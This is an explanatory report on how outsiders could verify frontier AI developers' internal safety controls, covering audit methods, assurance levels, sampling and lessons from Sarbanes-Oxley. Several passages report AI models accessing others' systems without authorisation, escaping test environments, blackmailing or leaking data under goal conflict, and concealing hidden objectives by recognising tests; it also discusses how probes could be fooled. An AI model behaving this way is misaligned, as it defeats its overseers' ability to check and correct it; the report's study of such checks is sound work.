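# Outside verification of AI developers' internal safety controls, and what would make developers accept it

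## What internal safety controls are and what an outside reviewer checks

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test new models for dangerous capabilities, decide who may use them, watch for misuse and deal with incidents, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. The largest developers publish their main rules as a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it then applies. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether a company follows its published policy.

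Investors checking a company's accounts, tax authorities checking its returns and safety inspectors checking its factories face the same difficulty. In each field, outsiders have found ways to examine the company's own controls, either because the law required it to let them in or because it got something in return.

The question became pressing for AI in 2026, when Anthropic disclosed four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed models that had reached beyond their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 29 September executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors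 by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Two controls, and two ways to fail

An internal control is a rule, process or technical barrier inside a company meant to prevent, detect or correct a particular failure. For example, a company might require two signatures on any large payment to keep an employee from sending money to a friend's firm or paying the wrong invoice. Similarly, an AI developer might require the staff responsible for a model's safety tests to sign off before its release, to keep the model from being released without the results in order to meet a launch date. Both rules stop one person from acting alone, and both leave a record that a reviewer can examine later.

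Such a rule can be badly designed or not followed, and auditors test for each problem separately. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if people followed it, and operating effectiveness is whether they did follow it over a period. Both tests are standard in financial auditing, and the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) says reliable accounts depend in part on both kinds of effectiveness. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, sets the American rules for auditing financial controls in *AS 2201*. These rules also require the person who performs a control to have the authority and competence to do it. That condition matters for AI. For example, a sign-off from an engineer who has no power to delay a launch would not meet it.

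The two-signature rule is badly designed if one manager holds both passwords. So is the release rule if it covers only public launches, since employees may have used the model inside the company for months by then. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that current outside checks largely leave out the risks of internal use before release.

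To find out whether a developer follows a sound rule in practice, a reviewer has to look for evidence of its use. Gomez and colleagues suggest reading the minutes of the board and its risk committee for any release that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. They would also compare cryptographic fingerprints of the model the safety team tested and the model customers received, to confirm that they are the same. Finally, they would ask for documented cases in which the safety framework halted or materially changed a decision. If a developer has no such case, it may not have faced a decision that required the framework to intervene, or the framework may have no influence on its decisions. The reviewer would need further evidence to tell which.

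In financial auditing, a control can count as effective even if it occasionally fails, because no control gives absolute assurance. A serious weakness can also exist before it has caused any error, so under the PCAOB standard the auditor asks whether there is a reasonable possibility of failure. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's release rule could be defective even if every model released so far has turned out harmless.

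### Who does the checking, and what each can see

Large companies usually divide this work among several groups. A widely used scheme for this is the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies the model to AI. The people who make and ship the product are responsible for its risks. Specialists in fields such as compliance or security support and challenge them. An internal audit team examines how well both groups do their jobs, and external auditors and regulators are outside the company.

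The people who run a control know it best. A release manager, for example, knows which exceptions came up last month, who pressed for them and what happened before anyone signed off. But they also have reasons to find the control adequate. Schuett points out that the researchers who develop a model often run its evaluations too, and that pausing development would be so expensive that everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are sufficient.

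An internal audit team is part of the company but independent of senior management, and it reports to the board of directors. (Writers on AI also use "internal audit" for any audit that a company performs on itself.) Under professional standards, the team should have unrestricted access to records, systems and staff, which is more than outsiders usually get.

Gomez and colleagues would have the team audit an AI developer at three levels. Model-level audits examine the model's behaviour and the tests of it, including whether the dangerous-capability tests reflect what the model can really do and whether its filters hold when someone tries to get round them. System-level audits cover the infrastructure and processes around the model, such as access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who decides on a release and what information that person has.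 Findings about the model are the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most to produce and go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new techniques. Findings about governance are cheap to produce and last longer, but they can stop matching what is happening in the technical systems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and written incident policies but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

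An auditor's conclusions depend on the material they can access. Organisation charts and policies show what the company intends. Written procedures and system documentation let the auditor judge whether a control's design is adequate. The auditor needs interviews, walkthroughs and incident records to learn whether staff quietly work around the control, and logs, test results and sometimes the model itself to learn whether a technical barrier holds. Access to the model is the most dangerous to grant, because a thief who obtained its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run it without safeguards. Gomez and colleagues propose limiting this danger with sealed rooms, short sessions and monitoring of the auditors. If the company still refuses access, they want the auditor to claim only limited assurance and explain why.

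Internal auditors have weaknesses too. The company pays them, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture the function. He and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also warn that they may lack the expertise to assess technical risks. An expert who transfers from the safety team may end up auditing a control they helped build. As a compromise, Gomez and colleagues prefer a head of internal audit on the company's payroll who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs, so that the most sensitive material can stay with employees. The timing of audits is harder to fix. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major AI model release roughly every 110 days. With annual audits, a finding could be three releases old before anyone revisited it.

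Before the accord, AI developers showed few signs of this kind of checking. Schuett, working from public information, found no internal audit function at the leading companies. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues wrote that the available assurance consisted mostly of security certificates and tests of particular models, with little evidence that it covered governance or compliance with the safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits signatories to assign responsibility for such assurance and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets each company choose who does the work.

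An external auditor carries more weight with outsiders because it doesn't report to anyone inside the company, but it depends on what the company hands over. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and a structured checklist. METR judged where the evidence was strong and where it was limited, mostly without directly inspecting the underlying sensitive material. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers typically grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the review.

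A financial auditor in the United States has more power. If the company restricts the scope of the audit, the PCAOB requires the auditor to decline to give an opinion or to withdraw. The auditor may use the internal team's work only to the extent that the team is competent and objective. The greater the risk associated with a control, the more of the testing the auditor must do personally.

The board committee has the most power but the least direct view of what happens inside the company. Directors can replace executives, and according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the board is the only body that oversees senior management's decisions. Yet most directors work part-time and rely on what executives choose to tell them. Schuett describes internal audit as the board's remedy for this. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit reports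 how reliable that account is. Schuett cites OpenAI as a cautionary case. In 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett concedes that many details were not public and that an internal audit team might not have changed anything.

### Audits, certificates, tests and inspections

People use "audit" for several kinds of outside scrutiny that answer different questions.

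| Kind of scrutiny | Who does it | Question | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| External audit | An independent outside party | Do the company's controls meet stated criteria? | A stated conclusion |
| Certification | An approved body | Does the company meet a particular standard? | A formal statement that it does |
| Model evaluation | The developer or outside testers | What can the model do, or what does it tend to do? | Test results |
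| Government inspection | Officials with legal powers | Does the company obey the law? | Findings, and possibly orders or penalties |

In AI, the most common confusion is between audits and model evaluations. Schuett counts METR as an auditor but notes that METR does not see itself as one. If outside testers find that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, their finding does not show whether the company would have held the model back if the result had been different. A developer may also follow its sign-off procedure exactly and still approve a model on the basis of a poor test. Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and decision-making, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security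 claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

"Relevant standards" is the difficult part of that definition, because an external audit needs criteria and there are few for AI developers that everyone accepts. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the White House accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. Two auditors could therefore both conclude that a developer's controls work but mean different things by it.

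Government involvement need not include inspection either. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to their models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. This access lets officials examine a model but gives them no power to enter the company and check who approved its release.

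### What a state can offer

Outside review costs a company staff time, exposes its secrets to more people and may turn up faults that a regulator or a plaintiff can use. If the law does not compel review, the state has to make it worth the company's while. A regulatory benefit is what the state gives in return, and it can take several forms:

- Fewer inspections, as when a safety agency takes a workplace off its routine list because reviewers have found the controls there to be good.
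- Lower penalties for a violation that the company found through its own checks, reported and put right.
- Earlier certainty. A tax authority might give its view of a transaction before the company files its return, where other taxpayers wait years for an audit.
- A better position in court, for example a law that lets the company offer a favourable review as evidence that it took reasonable care.
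- Access to contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing of AI, with the strictest ones in fields such as health and defence.

Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask how good a developer's controls are. They propose legal protections, called safe harbours, for researchers and auditors who examine AI systems in good faith. These protect reviewers and help developers only indirectly, by making competent reviewers easier to find.

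Most of these benefits spare a company something unpleasant, so their value depends on how unpleasant it would be. A promise of fewer inspections or smaller fines means little to a company that faces no inspections or fines. The background threat is the set of inspections, penalties, lawsuits or stricter laws that a company expects if it does not volunteer. Contracts are a partial exception, because a company may want the business even if it does not fear the regulator.

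AI developers in the United States can't easily judge how serious the threat of regulation is. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. That gives the signatories some reason to show that voluntary review works. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules and told reporters that the companies should police themselves.

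## How a review of an AI developer's controls is carried out

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, nobody had carried out a full audit of a frontier AI developer. Most outside reviewers tested models with no more access than an ordinary customer has. Proposals for a fuller audit therefore borrow their steps from finance, information security and other fields where audits are routine. To illustrate these steps, suppose a developer states in its safety framework that nobody can access the weights of its most capable model without approval.

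### From a promise to a test

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope, meaning which models, which parts of the company and which period the auditor will examine. If the scope is too narrow, an accurate result can still mislead. A developer may run many versions of its models at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may find the flagship product well controlled and miss a riskier version elsewhere. In the weights example, the auditor would need to know every place that holds a copy of the weights, including any data centre a customer controls.

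The auditor also needs criteria to judge the company against. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) use the company's own safety framework as the criteria and ask only whether the company follows it. They call this a compliance review because "audit" usually implies a more formal process and a higher level of assurance.

Commitments in a safety framework are often too vague to test directly. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each one into an objective, a concrete outcome that has to hold, and then listing the controls that support it. In one of their examples, the objective is that a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a model is safe, remains accurate after the model's release. The controls include having two named staff members monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats quarterly and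 holding a meeting after each release. A reviewer can answer yes or no to whether each control is in place. For access to the model's weights, the control might be that a security manager approves every grant before it takes effect.

Then the auditor asks for evidence, which the company has reason to be careful about sharing. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest recording every file a reviewer opens and splitting sensitive duties between reviewers. Auditors also need protection from the company. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't observe, and a promise that it won't train its models on the auditor's questions, which could prepare them for the test. They also want the auditor to assume that missing evidence would have been unfavourable if the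 company refuses access without good reason.

After gathering the evidence, the auditor tests the control's design. For example, the auditor checks whether an administrator can open the weights without going through the approval system, whether a manager can approve their own request, and whether the rule covers backup copies. The auditor might also follow one request from start to finish with the staff who handle it.

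### What a clean sample can rule out

To test whether staff followed the rule, the auditor picks past grants of access at random and looks for an approval of each by an authorised person, dated before the access began. The list of grants should come from the storage system's own log, because the approval records would omit any grant that nobody approved.

If a share *p* of all grants lacked approval, the probability that a random sample of *n* grants would contain no failures is

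(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of grants lacked approval, the chance of drawing 59 grants that all had approval would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The chance would be lower at a higher failure rate, so a sample of 59 with no failures rules out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. To allow for one failure in the sample and still draw the same conclusion, an auditor has to plan for 93 grants.

The same 59 clean grants are weak evidence against a lower failure rate. If 1% of grants lacked approval, a sample of 59 would still contain no failures 55% of the time. The number of clean grants needed to rule out a given failure rate is roughly three divided by that rate, so ruling out 0.01%, or one grant in 10,000, takes about 30,000.

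Sampling works well for frequent routines, such as access requests, security alerts and checks on new customers. These produce many similar events and a record of each, and the company can usually survive a few failures while it fixes the cause. If the records are digital, the auditor may not need a sample, because a computer can compare every grant of access with the list of approvals. This comparison shows only that someone approved each request, and the auditor would have to look further to find out whether that person considered it properly.

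Rare catastrophic failures are much harder to assess by sampling. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, so a failure rate that would be excellent for paying invoices could be disastrous for protecting weights. The thief may also never request access, so the theft wouldn't appear among the access grants the auditor sampled. Some of the most important controls also operate too rarely to sample. If a developer made three major releases in a year, an auditor could examine all three and still know little about the fourth, which might involve a more dangerous model and more pressure to launch. In such cases the auditor has to rely mostly on examining the control's design and deliberately trying to defeat it. Homewood and colleagues include rehearsals of the company's incident response among the tests a reviewer might run.

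### From findings to follow-up

If the auditor finds three unapproved grants, the next task is to learn why. The manager may have been on holiday, or the research team may have had a way round the system for years. The staff probably know but may not say. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons for silence, including fear of retaliation, worry about confidentiality agreements and a shared financial interest in the next launch. They recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear instructions from management about what employees may disclose.

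Brundage and colleagues would let the company see draft findings, correct factual errors and add missing context, with its replies on the record. An arbitrator would settle disputes the two sides can't resolve. The company may also fix problems before the auditor publishes its report. That is good for safety, but if the report left out the original failure, readers couldn't tell whether a control had worked all year or had been repaired last week.

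The final report should state the scope, what the auditor excluded and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and the recommended fixes. Under the proposal, the board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. The public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

A finding changes little if the company can ignore it. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company decide before the review which areas a failure must be in to cause a delay, and which actions, such as a release or a training run, it would delay. But they let the company act only on the findings it agrees with, which weakens the proposal. A company in a hurry to launch would also be tempted to make the quickest fix that ends the delay, so the auditor should test the repaired control again.

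A review's conclusions also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, holding a separate review after each major release or incident, and using automated monitoring for anything that changes daily. A favourable conclusion would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed materially. A drawback of fixed dates is that employees may behave better when they know a review is coming. Homewood and colleagues point out that this can be useful if the review coincides with a release, because staff are then most careful when the risk is highest.

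### How much review a company might choose

Homewood and colleagues reduce the design of a voluntary review to six questions and suggest three packages of answers.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts it? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What information do they use? | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Those, written procedures and staff interviews | All of these, plus records of daily work and technical evidence |
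| How do they assess compliance? | Against the safety framework as written | Against a short list of controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for key outsiders | A public summary, with detailed results for key outsiders |
| What happens after a failure? | The company delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
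| When does it happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) appear in every package because they have experience with compliance reviews and secret material, but Homewood and colleagues rate their AI expertise as low. Evaluation firms such as METR have deep knowledge of frontier models but no experience with compliance reviews, so the more ambitious packages combine both kinds of firm.

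A company can combine options from different columns, but some choices depend on others. There is little point in hiring an evaluation firm to read organisation charts, or in writing a detailed list of controls if the reviewer can't see the records needed to test them. Homewood and colleagues consider both the minimalist and the more ambitious packages feasible for a leading developer's first review. The minimalist one would provide very little assurance. In the weights example, the accounting firm would confirm that the company has a policy and a person in charge of it, but wouldn't check any grants of access.

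### Four levels of assurance

Reviews with the same name can differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside testing of several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents and key staff | Whether the system or its documents have glaring problems | All frontier developers, as a minimum |
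| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Whether practice matched policy in the areas examined, and whether the company picked favourable test results | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | Whether the company as a whole has significant safety gaps or undisclosed major training runs | No group yet; the leading developers should run pilots |
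| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Whether the company is deliberately deceiving its auditors, even on a small scale | No group yet; pilots should follow those for AAL-3 |

To review who can access the model weights, an AAL-1 auditor would read the access policy and ask the staff about it. An AAL-2 auditor would check a sample of the access grants. An AAL-3 auditor would monitor grants as they happen, and an AAL-4 auditor would also check whether someone had falsified the access log.

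Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They admit that work at this level would not count as an audit in some other fields, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. AAL-2 rests mainly on evidence that the auditor gathers directly, but the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively lying and that the unsampled parts resemble the sampled ones. They suggest, as a rough criterion, that developers should aim for AAL-2 if they have released a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

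Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2 and several million dollars a year at higher levels, though they call these figures very uncertain. These sums are small for a leading developer, and secrecy and disruption probably matter more, since an AAL-3 auditor would have continuous access to relevant internal messages and could question anyone. AAL-3 would also require someone other than the company to pay the auditor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

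### What developers describe as their practice

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives a narrower account of outside review. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. The report covers outside assessments of models and their safeguards, and explicitly excludes broader auditing and checks of legal compliance. It mixes approaches that members use with ones they have only considered, so it is poor evidence of how often such assessments happen.

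According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers bring in outsiders for three purposes. The first is to confirm the company's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, judge whether those tests measure the right thing, or check the argument that leads from the results to the decision to release. They usually rerun only the tests whose results were surprising, safety-critical or close to a danger threshold. The second purpose is to test the company's conclusions with different methods, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards. The third is to provide expertise the company lacks, for example in biological weapons. This work adds to the company's own testing more than it checks it.

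Checking a company's argument for release comes closest to an audit of its controls. A reviewer may notice, for example, that the company has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But the Forum acknowledges in its report that documents describe how a safeguard is meant to work, which may differ from how it performs under stress. A reviewer who sees only the documents has therefore tested only the safeguard's design.

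Brundage and colleagues disagree with the Frontier Model Forum most over access. The Forum wants assessors to receive the minimum information necessary, with training data and model weights protected. Brundage and colleagues want access to grow with the risk and the level of assurance, and they want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. A minimum-access rule better protects the company's secrets, but someone has to decide in advance what is necessary. If the company decides, the auditor is unlikely to see problems the company hasn't thought of.

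### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue that behavioural tests, which give a model tasks and examine its answers, cannot support some of the most important safety claims. They accept that such tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability or measure its bias, but argue that they cannot show that something is absent. For example, the tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test gives the same answers as a model that never had one.

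More tests would not solve this, partly because the sampling formula holds only if the sampled items are the same whether or not anyone checks them. A grant of access meets that condition, since it can't acquire an approval because an auditor has picked it. But if a model can recognise a test and behaves well whenever it does, the probability of a clean sample is close to 1 however many questions the auditor asks. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked data when their goals were in conflict, and could distinguish tests from real use.

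An auditor with access to a developer's internal test logs and records of computing use can find out whether the developer reported only its best results, whether customers received the model that the safety team tested, and whether the developer trained a model it never mentioned. These records would not reveal a model's objective that the developer itself hadn't noticed.

Seth and Sankarapu suggest examining the model's internals, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. In a study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare in ordinary use. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would contain 100 deceptive ones, and the probe would also flag about 10,000 honest ones. An auditor could use the probe to choose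 what to investigate, but a flag would not prove deception.

In one blind exercise, teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams that had the training data and tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team that had neither, so the result doesn't show how much the tools alone contributed.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which the developer supports a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence:

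- A probe that predicts from the model's internal state whether a prompt will trigger the behaviour. It must score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.
- An experiment that alters parts of the model to find out which ones the behaviour depends on.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the training produced the behaviour.

An outside verifier would reproduce all three inside a sealed computing environment and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. According to the paper, probes and small-scale alterations are feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full procedure is not yet feasible for the largest models.

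The objection they take most seriously is that internal evidence could mislead in the same way as behavioural evidence. A probe might give consistent results without tracking what makes the model safe, and a developer could train a model to pass the probe. They answer that three independent methods are harder to fool than one. If the trial fails, they recommend that governments ask developers to prove less.

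Their claim about what governments demand is less well supported than their argument about testing, because it rests on their reading of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, only four of which they checked against the primary legal text. They also concede that a company may satisfy the letter of a law by documenting its process or vouching for itself, even if nobody can verify the underlying property.

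An auditor of controls can partly avoid the problem. Some researchers design safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted permissions, to limit the damage a model could do even if it has a hidden objective. An auditor can test whether those safeguards exist and whether staff keep them running without establishing whether the model has such an objective. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this approach answers a different question, because the safeguards limit the risk only as long as they work.

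### The missing criteria

Even with complete access, an auditor needs criteria for deciding whether a company's controls are good enough. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which ask whether the framework and the way the company applies it are sufficient given the danger. An auditor can review compliance using the company's own documents, but reviewing adequacy requires a standard from another source. Brundage and colleagues found no set of audit criteria for frontier AI that was both generally accepted and detailed enough to use.

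Without a shared standard, an auditor can confirm only that a company follows its own rules. This rewards vague promises, because a developer that promises to keep its weights safe from foreign intelligence services may fail its review while a competitor that promises only "appropriate" security passes. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a commitment it could hardly break. They propose replacing such wording with conditions that trigger a specific action, and having reviewers list every commitment that was too vague to test.

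Brundage and colleagues suggest assembling criteria from regulations, international standards, industry practice and the companies' own commitments, with experts filling the gaps. They warn that companies will work to satisfy the checklist while the risks change if the criteria are too rigid, and can look for an auditor who interprets them leniently if they are too loose.

The industry has been slow to produce its own standards. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that a lack of technical standards made outside assessments hard to compare. It planned to publish a further document relating its members' practices to established testing standards, but its *Publications* page did not list one in September 2026. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. That is a month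 after their deadline for hiring the auditors.

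## Audits of financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Since 2004, American law has required larger listed companies to have an outside auditor examine their financial controls every year. Smaller companies can choose whether to buy the same audit, and few do. Their choices, and two decades of research on what the audits cost and which problems they find, help show what outside review is worth to the company that pays for it.

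### Enron, WorldCom and section 404

Enron, an energy trader, hid debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, and filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. WorldCom, a telephone company, inflated its profits by recording billions of dollars of everyday costs as investments, and filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts of both. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act days after WorldCom's collapse.

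The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required listed companies to maintain internal accounting controls. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added a requirement to report on whether those controls work. Under section 404(a), the company's management assesses the controls and publishes its conclusion in the annual report. Under section 404(b), the company's outside auditor tests the same controls alongside its audit of the accounts and publishes an opinion on the controls.

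Both need criteria to judge the controls against. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires a recognised framework that a body of experts has developed through a proper process. It cites the framework that a group called COSO published in 1992 as an example. Because such a framework already existed, Congress could make the audit compulsory without having to write the criteria first.

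### How an auditor finds a material weakness

A material misstatement is an error in the accounts large enough to matter to investors. A material weakness is a fault in the controls, or a combination of faults, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch such an error. If even one material weakness exists at the end of the year, neither management nor the auditor can call the controls effective.

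Suppose a software company has sales of $400 million a year and a profit of $20 million. The auditor starts with the accounts where a serious error is most likely. December sales are an obvious candidate, because a salesperson short of a target may be tempted to book a January contract early. The company's control requires a finance manager to read every large contract before the sale enters the accounts. The auditor follows one contract from signature to ledger and concludes that a careful manager would notice a wrong date. The auditor then tests 25 contracts and finds that the manager approved four before receiving them.

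Next, the auditor asks how large an error these lapses could let through. If large December contracts total $30 million and the auditor treats an error of $1 million as material, a few misdated contracts could add up to a material error. But another control might catch them, such as a central team that compares the ledger with the signed contracts. If that team does its job, the manager's lapses are a lesser fault, which the auditor may need to report to the directors but not to the public. Without such a team, the company has a material weakness, even if all four contracts turn out to be dated correctly.

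In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists four discoveries that are warning signs in themselves: fraud of any size by senior managers, a correction of accounts already published, a material error that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed, and poor oversight by the directors responsible for the accounts.

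Two features of this method would be hard to transfer to AI. Auditors can express the possible error in money and compare it with a threshold, but there is no agreed limit for unapproved access to a model's weights. The opinion also describes the controls at the end of the financial year, so a company that repairs a weakness in September can receive a favourable opinion in December if the new control has run long enough to test. This encourages repairs, but an AI developer may release a dangerous model in March, before the repair.

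### Which exempt companies buy the audit

The SEC repeatedly postponed the outside audit required by section 404(b) for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted them from the audit, though their managers still have to assess the controls. The exemption covered about 5,500 companies, or 61% of all listed companies. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) counted how many exempt companies bought the audit anyway.

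| Year | Exempt companies | Bought the audit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6,333 | 80 | 1.3% |
| 2006 | 5,858 | 103 | 1.8% |
| 2007 | 5,530 | 160 | 2.9% |
| 2008 | 5,915 | 256 | 4.3% |
| 2009 | 6,285 | 435 | 6.9% |
| 2010 | 6,166 | 350 | 5.7% |
| 2011 | 5,459 | 299 | 5.5% |

Even when voluntary audits peaked, 93% of the companies that could decline the audit did so. The peak came when the SEC was due to end its postponement of the audit requirement in June 2010, and GAO thinks some companies were preparing for it. After Congress exempted these companies, the number of volunteers fell by almost a third in two years. This suggests that the prospect of a mandatory audit led some companies to volunteer, but that prospect can't explain all the volunteering, since there were still almost four times as many volunteers in 2011 as in 2005. Some had probably already paid to set up their controls.

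The financial crisis may also have inflated the 2009 figure. As share prices fell, the number of exempt companies rose by 370 in a year, while the number above the threshold fell by 469. Companies that dropped below it may have kept an audit they already had, which is a weaker sign of demand than buying one for the first time.

Exempt companies that volunteered for the audit seem to have had better controls to begin with. GAO cites a working paper in which Brown and colleagues found that volunteers showed more evidence of high-quality controls and had to correct their accounts less often. In an average year between 2005 and 2011, 7.5% of volunteers corrected published accounts, compared with 8.9% of other exempt companies, although the two rates were almost equal by 2011. Because well-run companies are more likely to volunteer, the lower rate doesn't show that the audit made volunteers more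 careful.

When GAO surveyed companies that had the audit, whether by choice or by law, they reported mostly internal benefits. An estimated 80% thought it had improved the quality of their controls, and 46% that it helped them prevent or detect fraud. No more than 30% saw a benefit in raising capital, trading of their shares or investors' confidence. About a quarter of the companies approached responded, and managers who have paid for an audit have some reason to think it was useful.

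Market data suggest that investors care about controls more than those managers believed. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk* (2009) reports that companies with deficient controls had a significantly higher cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand, after allowing for other risks. The paper uses both auditors' opinions and companies' own earlier disclosures. Lenders also charged companies with weak controls about 0.28 percentage points more in interest.

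These figures show how investors view weak controls, not what they would pay for an audit. A closer test comes from a rule that lets a large company leave a newly acquired business out of its control audit. Researchers used this exception to study whether investors would value voluntary audits, a question Accounting Today covered when politicians were considering a wider exemption. Investors reacted negatively when companies used the exception.

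For a small company, the benefit may still be too small to cover the fee. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000 in the year a company lost its exemption. If a company with $50 million of shares paid that much every year, it would spend about 0.4% of their value and, to recover the fee through cheaper equity alone, would need shareholders to accept a return about 0.4 percentage points lower. A company worth $5 billion could pay ten times as much and need a reduction of only 0.04 points.

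In theory, market pressure could still lead every sound company to buy an audit. If investors assumed the worst about any company without one, the company with the best controls would buy one, then the next best, until only the worst held out. But when the audit is expensive, many companies with good controls go without it, so investors can't infer much from its absence. Investors also need to know which companies have bought one. In 2013 GAO recommended that the SEC consider making companies state this clearly, and in 2020 the SEC added a box for it to the annual report form. Two representatives of credit-rating agencies later told GAO that a voluntary audit would raise their confidence in a company's accounts, but another said it might not affect the rating.

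### Costs and benefits of requiring the audit

Researchers could estimate the law's effects by comparing companies just below the $75 million threshold with those just above it, because the two groups are similar in most other ways. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, made this comparison while the smaller companies could still delay compliance. Companies that complied reported their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had hoped, but they also bore real costs, and on balance the law reduced the market value of small companies.

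That result covers management's assessment as well as the outside audit, so it doesn't isolate the auditor's effect. It also comes from the expensive early years. In 2007, the SEC and the PCAOB told managers and auditors to concentrate on the controls that mattered most to the accounts. An SEC study cited by GAO found that the average cost of the auditor's work on controls then fell from about $821,000 to $584,000.

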